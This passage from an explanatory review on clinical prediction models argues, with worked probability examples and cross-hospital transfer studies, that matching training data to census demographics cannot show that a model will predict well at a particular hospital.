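To look for other causes, Cao and colleagues matched female patients at the two health systems. The difference in performance persisted, so the patients' recorded characteristics could not fully explain it. According to the University of Michigan's account, low numbers were not the cause either, but VA clinicians may treat men and women differently. For example, they may have tested women's kidney function less often, which could cause concept shift. Matching cannot prove this because the women may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded,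 such as income and type of insurance, two possibilities that Ladhania and colleagues mention.

Google objected that Cao and colleagues had assessed the weaker of its two models. According to Fischer, the researchers chose the simpler model because the VA's system had limited computing capacity. The figures describe a reconstruction of that model and may overstate the gap in the stronger one. In 2022 the VA was still studying various approaches and had not put the model into widespread use.

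Later work suggests that a shortage of women in the training data does not always do such damage. In *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained models, including a version of DeepMind's neural network, on intensive care records from Switzerland and the United States. They trained the models on one sex, tested them on the other, and found no problem with the transfer. Another intensive care model, in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026), had an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both women and men.

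Intensive care units monitor all their patients closely, so clinicians there may test men and women more similarly. That would fit Michigan's explanation of the VA results, but Lyu and colleagues did not test it. They also used urine output, not just blood tests, to identify kidney injuries. This roughly tripled the share of Swiss patients who met the definition, so the newer models were predicting a much broader set of events.

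### What regulators ask for

Demands for better reporting grew partly because developers disclosed so little. In *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models*, Bozkurt, Cahan and colleagues (2020) reviewed 164 studies that used health records and found that 64% did not report race or ethnicity. Readers of those studies could not judge whether any racial or ethnic group was missing. Gaps remain in clinical AI more broadly, where the review *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) found that 44% of the US studies gave no information on ethnicity.

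The main regulatory texts go beyond reporting to recommend data that represent a model's intended patients, but none of them sets the national census as the standard. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice in medical devices. Under one principle, a sample of adequate size should represent the intended patient population (in age, sex, race and ethnicity, for example), how people will use the device, and the measurements it takes in. Under another, the device should be tested in clinically relevant conditions. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. The principles are not binding.

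The FDA similarly recommended in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that manufacturers explain how their data represent the device's intended population and examine performance in subgroups of that population. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers either, and it covers only software that counts as a medical device, which excludes some prediction tools.

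Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will set binding data requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. As adopted in 2024, it requires data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also take account of features particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who trains a model in large teaching hospitals and sells it to rural clinics would therefore have to consider how those clinics differ, even if the patients' race, age and sex were the same.

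These duties are due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the date from August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. They also extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make errors in small groups easier to find, since developers need data on ethnicity to compare results by ethnicity.

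If a model is meant for patients across the United States, a census comparison could help show that its training data represent those patients, but it would give no information about the care setting.

Under a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, which Ladhania and colleagues report is still in effect, US healthcare organisations that use AI "must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination". A vendor's table comparing its training population with the census does not show a hospital how well the model predicts for different groups of its own patients.

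## What probability theory says a demographic match can establish

Three sets of probabilities describe a hospital's patients and their records. P(A) is how common each demographic group A is. P(X | A) is how common each set of other recorded data X (such as diagnoses, vital signs and test results) is within a group, with the vertical bar meaning "given". P(Y | X, A) is the chance of the outcome Y for a patient in that group with those data. Multiplied together, they give the probability of any combination:

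P(A, X, Y) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Y | X, A)

For example, if 10% of a hospital's patients are women over 75, 20% of those women have a fever, and 15% of the women with a fever develop sepsis, then 0.3% of all its patients are women over 75 who have a fever and develop sepsis.

A census comparison checks only P(A), the distribution of demographic groups. Women over 75 could make up 10% of patients at two hospitals, but one hospital could have twice as many fevers among them, or half as much sepsis among those with a fever. The comparison doesn't check P(Y | X, A), the probability of the outcome given clinical findings and demographics, which is what a prediction model estimates.

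A census match also describes only the pooled sample's demographic distribution, P(A). If 40% of patients at one hospital are Black and none are at another of the same size, the pooled sample is 20% Black, although neither hospital's patient population is 20% Black.

Checking age and race separately, as the Cosmos comparison does, is incomplete even for the pool. In the table below, a sample of 1,000 patients has the same age totals and the same race totals as an imaginary nation of two racial groups.

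| | Under 65 | 65 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation: Black | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Nation: White | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Nation: total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sample: Black | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Sample: White | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Sample: total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The sample contains no younger Black patients and no older White ones. If the risk of a complication is 4% among its younger White patients and 12% among its older Black patients, the data cannot show whether the risk varies with age or with race. A model could predict either 4% or 12% for a younger Black patient and fit the sample equally well. Such gaps are unlikely in a pool as large as Cosmos.

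### When demographics would be enough

A demographic match would be enough if P(X, Y | A) were the same everywhere, meaning that patients of the same race, age and sex had the same distribution of illnesses, records and outcomes at every hospital. Hospitals could then differ only in their demographic mix, P(A). A model's overall error at a hospital would be the average of its error in each group, weighted by that group's share of the hospital's patients.

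Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.05 for patients under 65 and 0.12 for older patients. In a nation where 20% of patients are 65 or over, the average is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.064. At a hospital where 60% are 65 or over, it is 0.092. A test on a matched sample would give the developer the correct national figure, which supports the national reading of the claim. The hospital needs the two group errors and its own mix of patients, and the nation's mix does not enter the calculation. (The AUROC is not a simple weighted average, because it also compares patients from different groups, but the hospital's own mix would still determine it.)

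A match isn't necessary either. The developer could estimate the two group errors just as well from a sample in which half the patients were older. Training doesn't require a match if P(Y | X, A) is the same everywhere, the training data include enough patients with every profile, and the model learns the risk for each profile correctly. In this favourable case of covariate shift, the model's predictions would be calibrated at any hospital, even if both P(A) and P(X | A) differed from the training data.

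Real hospitals don't meet the condition that P(X, Y | A) is the same everywhere. A specialist hospital has a different P(X | A) from its neighbour, even if their demographics match. The weaker condition, that P(Y | X, A) is the same everywhere, can also fail between hospitals that treat very similar patients.

### Same demographics, different test ordering

In the earlier lactate example, suppose the two hospitals each have 10,000 patients, with identical demographics and the same 3.9% rate of sepsis. Clinicians at Hospital A test only the 10% of patients who look gravely ill, while those at Hospital B test 60%.

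| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Sepsis among tested patients | 300 (30%) | 360 (6%) | 660 (9.4%) |
| Untested patients | 9,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| Sepsis among untested patients | 90 (1%) | 30 (0.75%) | 120 (0.9%) |
| All sepsis | 390 (3.9%) | 390 (3.9%) | 780 (3.9%) |

A developer pools these records and trains a model whose only input is whether anyone ordered the test. The model gives every tested patient a risk of about 9.4% and every untested patient a risk of 0.9%. It is perfectly calibrated across the pool, but the true risk for tested patients is 30% at Hospital A and only 6% at Hospital B. The model predicts 177 cases at Hospital A and 603 at Hospital B, when each has 390. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they treat none of the 1,000 patients at Hospital A whose true risk is 30%.

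How well the model ranks patients by risk also differs between the hospitals. Its AUROC is 0.85 at Hospital A, where a test order is a strong sign of illness, and 0.67 at Hospital B, where a test order is a weak sign.

No demographic comparison could reveal the problem, because the two hospitals have the same demographics. Adding more hospitals wouldn't necessarily help, since the prediction for tested patients would still be an average over all tested patients in the pool. Hospitals that test many patients would dominate that average.

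The biology of sepsis could be the same at both hospitals. If the record also stated how ill each patient looked when the clinician decided whether to test, the risk for a given profile might be the same too. Concept shift therefore depends partly on what is missing from the record. A real model would usually have the lactate result and many other inputs, which would reduce the errors in this example but might not remove them.

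*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula for how pooling can hide errors. The paper applies it to a different kind of error, but the same algebra works for calibration. The pooled error for a group of patients equals the average of the hospitals' errors for that group, weighted by hospital size, plus the covariance between those errors and how common the group is at each hospital. In the lactate example, the prediction for tested patients is 20.6 percentage points too low at Hospital A and 3.4 points too high at Hospital B, so the weighted average is 8.6 points too low. But tested patients are six times as common at Hospital B, so the covariance adds back 8.6 points and the pooled error is zero.

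A study by You and colleagues found similar effects in intensive care records from 82 US hospitals, where dozens of measurements were each missing for 10% to 90% of patients. They calibrated predictions of death separately for patients with and without a particular measurement, aiming to make the predictions equally reliable for both groups. For one type of model, this reduced the error by 2.1 percentage points when they pooled the hospitals, but by only 0.7 points when they calculated each hospital's error first. Most of the difference arose because errors in opposite directions at different hospitals had cancelled out in the pooled evaluation.

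A developer might respond by leaving test ordering out of the model. In the example, the model would then predict 3.9% for everyone, which is right on average at both hospitals but useless for telling patients apart. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) examined this choice in intensive care. They trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and evaluated them on patients admitted at weekends, when patterns of testing differ. Models that ignored which tests clinicians ordered, and when, predicted deaths less well and transferred less well to the weekend.

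Testing habits also change over time. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle Performance Measure and Outcomes* reports that the share of patients with suspected sepsis at US hospitals who had a lactate test within 24 hours rose from 55.1% in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017. *Trends and Predictors of 90-Day Sepsis-Associated Readmissions Among Adults Hospitalized With Sepsis*, which used different records, reports that lactate results were unavailable for 32.9% of sepsis hospitalisations in 2018 and 50.4% in 2025. Some of that rise may have occurred because fewer results reached the dataset, rather than because clinicians ordered fewer tests, but a model's inputs change either way.

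### Why models fail to transfer

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that developers should usually expect a model to do worse at a new site. They report that even the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, from 1961, failed on data from elsewhere.

They explain the problem with a causal diagram. Causes (C) lead to a disease (Z), which has effects (E). In a heart attack, for example, a clot blocks an artery, heart muscle dies, and the patient has chest pain. Clinicians usually record these only indirectly, through observations (O) such as test results, images and billing codes. Selection decisions (S) determine what they record and when. The site (T) affects how common the causes are, how staff make observations, and which selection decisions they make. The model's target (Y) depends on the disease.

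The model's inputs are only observations, which the site influences, so P(Y | O) can differ between sites. If the inputs were the true causes and effects, knowing the site would not improve the prediction. In the lactate example, how ill the patient is belongs to E, the decision to test belongs to S, and the test order in the record belongs to O.

The diagram assumes that disease works the same way everywhere once a model has all the relevant causes and effects. That may be true in principle, but no record contains them all. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists unmeasured biological factors among the possible sources of concept shift between medical centres, along with standards of care and how intensively clinicians follow up patients.

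Lasko and colleagues divide the sources of failure into inherent ones, which arise from how hospitals generate data, and experimental ones, which developers can control.

Diet, exercise, genetics and exposure to chemicals or medicines vary from place to place, and so do the rates of the diseases they cause. The effect on a model depends on whether these causes are in the record. Smoking, for example, might be twice as common in one town as in another with the same demographics. If the hospitals in both towns record smoking, the difference is covariate shift. If neither does, patients with the same recorded profile have a higher risk of lung cancer in the first town, which is concept shift.

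**Care settings make different decisions about what to record, how and when.** Test results depend on instruments, chemicals and staff as well as on patients. Lasko and colleagues describe a model that used three-dimensional scans of the retina to decide which patients needed a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on scans like those used in training and 46% on scans from a different type of machine. The developers retrained only the part of the model that converted raw scans into a map of the eye's tissues, and the error rate on the new machine fell to 3%. The part that linked tissue damage to disease worked on the new machine without retraining.

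Patients' decisions to seek care also shape their records. In *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*, Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018) predicted the result of a blood test for heart damage in emergency patients. They compared people who had made more than eight visits to a hospital network in the previous year with people who had made fewer. When tested on the frequent visitors, a model based on past diagnoses and medications did significantly worse if it was trained on the less frequent visitors than if it was trained on other frequent visitors. Models based on electrocardiograms, which measure the heart's activity directly, performed about as well whichever group they were trained on. The two groups also differed in age and sex, so visiting habits may not explain the whole result.

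Two hospitals may use different codes for equivalent laboratory tests, even when both codes come from the same international system. A variable can also have the same name at two hospitals but a different meaning. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) investigated a readmission model that lost accuracy for some groups of patients when it was used at another hospital. The most important variable behind the change was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals' datasets counted differently. Definitions of the outcome can also differ, as they have for sepsis.

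The other experimental failures have even less to do with demographics. Besides overfitting, Lasko and colleagues warn of information leaks, in which the training data contain clues that won't be available in use. For example, a developer might end sepsis patients' records at the onset of sepsis but keep everyone else's until discharge. The model could then learn that coming off a ventilator, which usually happens near discharge, is a sign that a patient won't develop sepsis.

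A model can also predict a different risk from the one a clinician needs to know. In 1997, developers trained a model to predict whether patients with pneumonia would die when they received the usual hospital care, because they wanted to know who could safely go home. Patients with asthma were more likely than others to survive, but only because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could therefore put patients with asthma in danger, even if its patients had the same demographics as those in the training data.

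Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much each source contributes. Their paper gives good reasons to expect failures but does not establish how often they happen or how large they are.

### Outcomes that happen elsewhere

Hospitals also miss outcomes when their patients receive care elsewhere. If a patient returns to a different hospital after discharge, the first hospital's records may show no readmission. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, defines observability as the share of true outcomes that appear in a hospital's records. If there are no false records of outcomes, the rate that a model learns is:

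recorded rate = true rate × observability

Yan estimated the observability of readmissions, meaning the share that a health system's own records capture, for patients with kidney failure at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Medicare claims should include readmissions to any hospital, so Yan used claims from across the state and gave more weight to patients who resembled Duke's. The estimated true readmission rate was 27.4%, compared with 25.1% in Duke's records, so Duke captured about 91.6% of readmissions.

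The figure was 92.6% for non-Hispanic Black patients and 57.2% for Hispanic patients. The estimated true rates in these groups were almost equal, at 26.8% and 26.3%, but the recorded rates were 25.8% and 15.1%. A model trained on Duke's records could therefore predict a much lower risk for Hispanic patients. The 57.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 93 hospital stays, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval (31% to 84%) is below the figure for Black patients.

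More Hispanic patients in the training data would make the recorded rate more precise without making it correct, and testing the model on the same hospital's records wouldn't reveal the error. Yan simulated a case in which group membership affected whether the hospital recorded the outcome but not the true outcome itself. Adding group membership to the model made its calibration on recorded outcomes more similar across the two groups, but also made it predict the true outcomes more accurately for one group than for the other.

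Sites also differ in what they can observe. The only hospital in a remote county probably records most of its patients' return visits, while one of several hospitals in a city may miss many.

### Reweighting the training data

When training patients differ from a hospital's patients, a developer can reweight them, which means counting some patients more than others so that the sample resembles the target population. Each patient's weight is

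p_T(X) / p_S(X)

where p_T(X) is how common that patient's profile is at the target hospital and p_S(X) is how common it is in the training (source) data. In this formula, X includes demographics. The weighted average of a model's errors on the training patients is then an estimate of its average error at the target hospital. The developer needs the target patients' profiles but not their outcomes.

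The model with an error of 0.05 for patients under 65 and 0.12 for older patients has an average error of 0.057 if 10% of its training patients are older. To estimate its error at a hospital where half the patients are older, we weight each older training patient by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each younger one by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted average is 0.085, which is correct for that hospital if the error within each age group is the same there.

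Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the formula to outcomes that become known only when a clinician orders a test. They also divide each known outcome by the chance that a patient with that profile has a known outcome. If clinicians test one in four such patients, each tested patient counts four times. The method requires four assumptions:

- The risk for a given profile is the same at the source and the target (covariate shift).
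- Every profile found at the target is also reasonably common at the source (overlap).
- Among source patients with the same recorded profile, those with a known outcome have the same risk as those without one (selection on observables).
- Every profile at the source has some chance of a known outcome (positivity).

Developers can look for profiles that are rare or absent in their data, but they cannot use the available data to directly test the assumptions of covariate shift or selection on observables. Selection on observables fails, for example, if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey and sweaty and nobody records this. Ulichney and Coston tested the method on data from real hospitals and on artificial data. When they broke either assumption in the artificial data, the estimates from every method they compared became increasingly biased.

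Reweighting a sample to match the census uses only race, age and sex, so it corrects only their distribution, P(A). It would give the right answer for a new population if P(X, Y | A) were the same everywhere. It would change nothing in the lactate example, because the demographics already match and every weight is 1.

Adding test ordering to the weights wouldn't correct the developer's estimate either. To make the pool resemble Hospital A, the developer would reduce the share of tested patients from 35% to 10%. But 9.4% of the tested patients in the reweighted pool would still have sepsis, compared with 30% at Hospital A, so the developer would expect the same incorrect total of 177 cases there.

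### The limits of adapting to an unseen hospital

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) set an upper limit on how often a model that makes yes-or-no predictions can be wrong in a new population. Leaving aside the uncertainty from finite samples, it is:

error at the target ≤ error at the source + difference in inputs + λ

Two models of the chosen type may disagree more often in one population than in the other, and the middle term is the largest such difference across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model of that type could achieve across the two populations. A hospital can estimate the middle term from its patients' recorded data, but estimating λ requires outcomes from both populations. A comparison of race, age and sex covers only some of the inputs and gives no information about λ.

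*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that λ is still needed under covariate shift, when the risk for each profile is the same in both places. A developer who has inputs and outcomes from the source but only inputs from the target has no guarantee that the model will work in the target, even if covariate shift holds and the two sets of inputs are very similar. For any training method and any number of patients, there is a possible target for which the model has at least a 50% chance of being wrong about at least half the patients.

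The proof numbers patient profiles along a line. Patients at the source, none of whom has the disease, all have odd-numbered profiles, while those at the target all have even-numbered ones. Any model that divides the line at a single cut-off will put almost the same share of patients on each side at both places, so the inputs look very similar. But at the target, either everyone or no one might have the disease. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no profile occurs at both places. The developer's data are the same in both cases, so a model that is right in one must be wrong in the other.

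Reweighting doesn't solve this problem. Ben-David and colleagues describe two situations with the same source data and the same target inputs. Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to almost zero in one, but increases it from zero to almost 100% in the other. The developer cannot know which situation applies without outcomes from the target.

These are artificial worst cases, so they rule out a guarantee but don't show that models usually fail. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) cites a later proof that learning can succeed under covariate shift when the source and target overlap sufficiently. But this means overlap in complete patient profiles, and with dozens of inputs, few patients have exactly the same profile. Overlap also doesn't help when the risk for the same profile differs between hospitals. In the lactate example, the model fails at both hospitals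 even though each has plenty of tested and untested patients.

The impossibility results apply only when the developer has no outcomes from the target, and even a few outcomes can reveal a large error. If staff at Hospital A checked the records of 100 tested patients, they would expect to find about 30 cases of sepsis, while the model would have predicted 9.

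## Retrospective experiments that move models between hospitals

Hospitals already have outcome records for past patients, so researchers can train a model on one hospital's records and test it on another's without waiting for new cases. These experiments test whether a model works across sites more directly than a census comparison can. Few were designed to study demographic matching, but several describe their patients in enough detail to show how similar the hospitals' patients were.

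### Four hospitals in one Boston system

In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) moved models between Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH), McLean, Brigham and Women's, and Faulkner. All four hospitals are in the same area, belong to the same health system and share databases. The models predicted whether patients with mood or psychotic disorders would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The inputs were age, sex, race, length of stay, and whether the record listed psychosis, a mood disorder, anxiety or a substance use disorder.

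Ren and colleagues trained each hospital's models on the same number of stays, so that the larger hospitals had no advantage, and averaged the results of 100 repetitions. They tested each model on other patients from its own hospital and on patients from the other three. They put each patient who had stayed at several hospitals in either the training set at all of them or the test set at all of them, so no model was tested at another hospital on patients it had been trained on.

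The main measure was the F1-score, which combines PPV with sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients whom the model flags:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Suppose 60 patients return and a model flags 50, of whom 30 return. The PPV is 60%, the sensitivity is 50%, and the F1-score is 0.55. A perfect model scores 1. In Boston, the average F1-score was 0.661 when models were used at their own hospital and 0.616 when they were moved to another.

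Ren and colleagues then reweighted the training patients to resemble those at the receiving hospital in age, sex, race, diagnoses and length of stay. This corrects for much more than a census match does, but almost none of the scores improved substantially. Adding insurance type and three neighbourhood measures, such as household income, made no discernible difference to the reweighted results.

The failure of reweighting is consistent with concept shift but doesn't prove it. Reweighting also wouldn't help a model that had already learned the right risk for every profile, even if the two hospitals' patients differed. The separate regression equations for each hospital are better evidence. The share of White patients was similar at McLean (81.6%) and MGH (80.8%), but anxiety had opposite associations with readmission. With the other inputs held constant, a diagnosis of anxiety multiplied the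 odds of readmission by 0.631 at MGH and by 1.095 at McLean. That would lower a 43% risk at MGH to about 32% and raise a 28% risk at McLean to about 30%.

However, the average patient was 35 at McLean and 46 at MGH. The equations adjusted for age, but anxiety could still mean something different in younger patients. McLean is also a dedicated psychiatric hospital. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may see more complex cases and that the hospitals' coding practices may differ.

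Brigham and Women's and Faulkner were more alike demographically. At both hospitals, about 60% of patients were White and 22% were Black, and the average age was 41, although Brigham and Women's had more women (57% against 44%). Psychosis was nearly twice as common at Faulkner, at 38.4% of stays compared with 20.9%. Yet only 21.1% of Faulkner's stays led to a readmission, compared with 32.9% at Brigham and Women's. A model calibrated at one of these hospitals could easily predict the wrong readmission risks at the other.

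None of the models predicted well even for its own hospital's patients, which limits what the experiment can show. MGH was the only hospital where a model's AUROC for its own patients exceeded 0.6. Shuffling race among the patients lowered the accuracy of one type of model by less than half a percentage point at every hospital, and shuffling age or sex lowered it by less than one point. When the inputs predict the outcome this weakly, moving or reweighting a model can't change its performance much. The F1-scores also look too high for such low AUROCs, given that most patients did not return. They may come from a version of the measure that also counts patients correctly left unflagged, so the gap between 0.661 and 0.616 is more informative than either number.

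A model trained at McLean did transfer to MGH, where it ranked patients almost as well as MGH's own model. Ren and colleagues point out that length of stay was the most important input at both hospitals, and that MGH's readmissions were easier to predict.

### Loss over time and loss over distance

In a much larger test, Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied three readmission models trained on data from one children's hospital. One model covered children with no hospital stay in the previous six months, another covered children with a recent stay, and the third covered infants under six months. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* reports how they applied the models to 835,169 discharges from 47 other American children's hospitals and to later patients at the original hospital.

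| Model | AUROC at home hospital, 2016–2018 | AUROC at home hospital, 2019 | Median AUROC at 47 other hospitals, 2019 (range) | Other hospitals with adequate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent stay | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) | 9 |
| Recent stay | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) | 3 |
| Infants | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 (0.53–0.74) | 9 |

Each model's AUROC was more than 0.1 lower at the new hospitals than at the home hospital in 2016–2018. It fell nearly as much at the home hospital in 2019, so the drop cannot all be attributed to the change of hospital. Carroll and colleagues suggest that seasonal changes in viruses may have contributed. The 2016–2018 figures may also have been too high, because they come from the stays used to fit the models, and the models included an adjustment for each individual patient.

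The averages hide large differences in performance between hospitals. The infant model performed about as well as guessing at one hospital and moderately well at another. This was the widest range of any model, though some of it could be due to chance at hospitals with few readmitted infants.

Calibration was poor at most of the 47 hospitals, and the errors varied in direction. The model for children with a recent stay underestimated risk at every level in one hospital and overestimated it for high-risk children in another, so no single national correction could fix both. However, Carroll and colleagues judged calibration partly by whether its errors were statistically significant. A typical hospital had about 16,000 discharges, enough that the model can fail the test there because of errors too small to matter to clinicians. The study also doesn't report the home hospital's calibration in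 2019, so we can't tell how many of the failures were due to distance.

A model can also perform worse at a new hospital even when its performance holds up over time. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model built at a Shanghai hospital to predict which patients would stay more than four days after lung surgery. Its AUROC was 0.714 in the original patients and 0.719 in patients from the following year, but 0.624 in 626 patients from a hospital in Seoul.

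The calibration slope also fell, from 1.11 in the later Shanghai patients to 0.57 in Seoul. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. The share of patients with a long stay was similar in both cities (46.5% in the original Shanghai group and 49.7% in Seoul), so comparing outcome rates would have given little warning.

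Surgeons removed a whole lobe of the lung in 13.4% of the original Shanghai patients and 53.0% of the Seoul patients, who were also older. Zhu and colleagues warn that a four-day stay may not mean the same thing in both hospitals, because discharge practices can differ. The experiment shows that accuracy fell, but not which of these differences caused the drop.

### Different codes for the same drug

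Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, traced some of the loss in performance to the way hospitals store their data. They trained a model on 153,821 stays at one American health system and tested it at five others. For moderate or severe kidney injury within 48 hours, the AUROC was 0.81 in later patients at the original system and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the others.

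All six systems had converted their records to a common format, but they still used different codes within it. Of the 38,920 variables at the original system, only 1,933 existed at all six. The second most important input to the model was a particular code for injections of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. None of the other five systems used that code, so the model could not count the drug towards their patients' risk. Glucose tests caused a similar problem because some systems relied on results from blood serum and others on test strips.

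Even when systems used the same code for a variable, its association with kidney injury could differ. Haemoglobin, for example, had opposite associations with kidney injury at two of the systems. Song and colleagues found that recorded haemoglobin levels among patients with moderate or severe injury were systematically higher at one of the two, which may explain the reversal.

The researchers also trained new versions of the model on each receiving system's own records. At one system, the new version had an AUROC of 0.83 for kidney injury of any severity, compared with 0.71 for the transferred model. Both versions predicted the same outcome in the same patients, so the gap cannot be due to these patients being harder to rank. The system's patients were 74.2% White, compared with 74.3% at the original system, but only 21% were over 65, compared with 36%. The transferred model's calibration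 there was not significantly worse than the new version's, so most of the measurable loss in performance was in ranking.

Song and colleagues looked for a warning sign that hospitals could check before they had any outcome data. They measured how much the distributions of the model's 13 most important inputs, most of them clinical, differed between the original system and each of the others. This difference correlated at 0.95 with the loss of AUROC. That correlation is probably too high, because there were only five receiving systems and they chose 13 inputs because that number gave the strongest correlation. But when they repeated the analysis with other types of model and with each system in turn as the source, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for 16 of 18 models.

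They concluded that building a "truly generalizable model requires truly representative data", but considered this almost infeasible while hospitals keep their records separate. Judging by what went wrong in their experiment, such data would have to represent how hospitals code drugs and laboratory tests as well as their patients' race, age and sex.

### Changing one thing at a time

Two health systems can differ in their patients, codes and definitions at once. Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025), in *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, tried to separate some of these differences. They built 475 models to predict nine conditions, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis, over the following year. The data came from five American databases, one German and one Japanese.

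For each condition, they varied the patients, the outcome definition and the database. The patients could be people making their first healthcare visit of 2017, people receiving a flu vaccine, or everyone in the database on 1 January. The outcome definition could be broad or narrow, such as any diagnosis of a heart attack or only a diagnosis made during a hospital stay. They then tested every model on every combination available for its condition.

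Changing the patients or the outcome definition within a database had little effect on AUROC, but changing the database often had a large one. Calibration was unstable after any of the three changes, and most unstable when the database changed. A hospital that checks only AUROC could therefore miss poor calibration caused by a different outcome definition.

These results show that something about a database matters besides the rule for choosing patients, but they don't rule out demographics. One of the American databases covers people with Medicare and another people with Medicaid, so switching databases could greatly change patients' ages and incomes, as well as the codes used and the purpose of the records. Some people also appeared in more than one of the three patient groups, which may have made performance within a database look more stable than it was. Reps and colleagues did not test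 whether recalibration would have fixed the predictions.

### Transfers between intensive care databases

Researchers often use intensive care records for transfer experiments because several large databases are available. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) used HiRID from Switzerland and MIMIC-IV and eICU from the United States, which together contained 216,536 stays. They converted the data to a common format and applied the same definition of sepsis to all three databases, which removed two of the usual obstacles.

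The transferred models still did worse than locally trained ones. Three types of neural network were transferred between the Swiss database and each American one, in both directions. Their AUROCs were between 0.60 and 0.69, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for networks trained on the receiving database. The local network had the higher AUROC in all 12 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.13.

Tranchellini and colleagues compared 48 clinical measurements, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, across the databases. They found medium or large differences in 16 to 18 of them between the Swiss database and each American database, but in only seven between the two American databases. They did not test transfers between the American databases, so the experiment doesn't show whether that greater similarity would have led to better predictions.

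MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital and eICU from many, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether variety in the training data helps. On Swiss patients, two of the three networks did better after training on eICU than on MIMIC-IV, but only by about 0.01. The third did slightly worse.

A smaller experiment also had poor results, but it is much harder to interpret. In *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,324 intensive care stays from eICU to predict death, then tested them on a demonstration version of MIMIC. The AUROCs ranged from 0.598 to 0.642, but the test included only 110 stays and 33 deaths. With so few patients, a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.12 in each direction, so the models' true performance could be anywhere from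 useless to fairly good.

The test patients were also unusual, because the creators of the demonstration database chose people who had eventually died. In the test data, 30.0% of stays ended in death, compared with 8.8% in the training data. One model flagged nobody at a threshold of 50%, but Robalino-Díaz and colleagues found that it had also flagged nobody in its own database, so this result can't be attributed to the transfer.

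Some models transfer much better. *Association of early chloride-bicarbonate joint phenotypes with in-hospital mortality* describes a model, trained on MIMIC-IV, that predicts whether patients with sepsis will die in hospital. In 23,824 stays from eICU, 4,305 of which ended in death, its AUROC was 0.789. The calibration slope was 0.846, and the predicted risks were somewhat too high on average. The model could rank patients usefully without local training, though a hospital would probably want to recalibrate it.

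The choice of outcome may partly explain why these results differ from Tranchellini and colleagues'. Hospitals reliably record deaths on their own wards, but whether a case is recorded as sepsis depends partly on what clinicians order.

### Dividing a loss between patients and relationships

When a model's error rises at a new hospital, researchers can estimate how much of the rise comes from a different mix of patients and how much from different errors for the same kind of patient. *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, which examined a readmission model earlier, uses this formula:

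E_T[ℓ] − E_S[ℓ] = (E_T[Z_S] − E_S[Z_S]) + E_T[Z_T − Z_S]

Here ℓ is the error for one patient, and E_S and E_T are averages over patients at the source and the target. Z_S and Z_T are the model's average errors at each place for patients with a given profile. The term in brackets is due to covariate shift, and the last term is due to concept shift.

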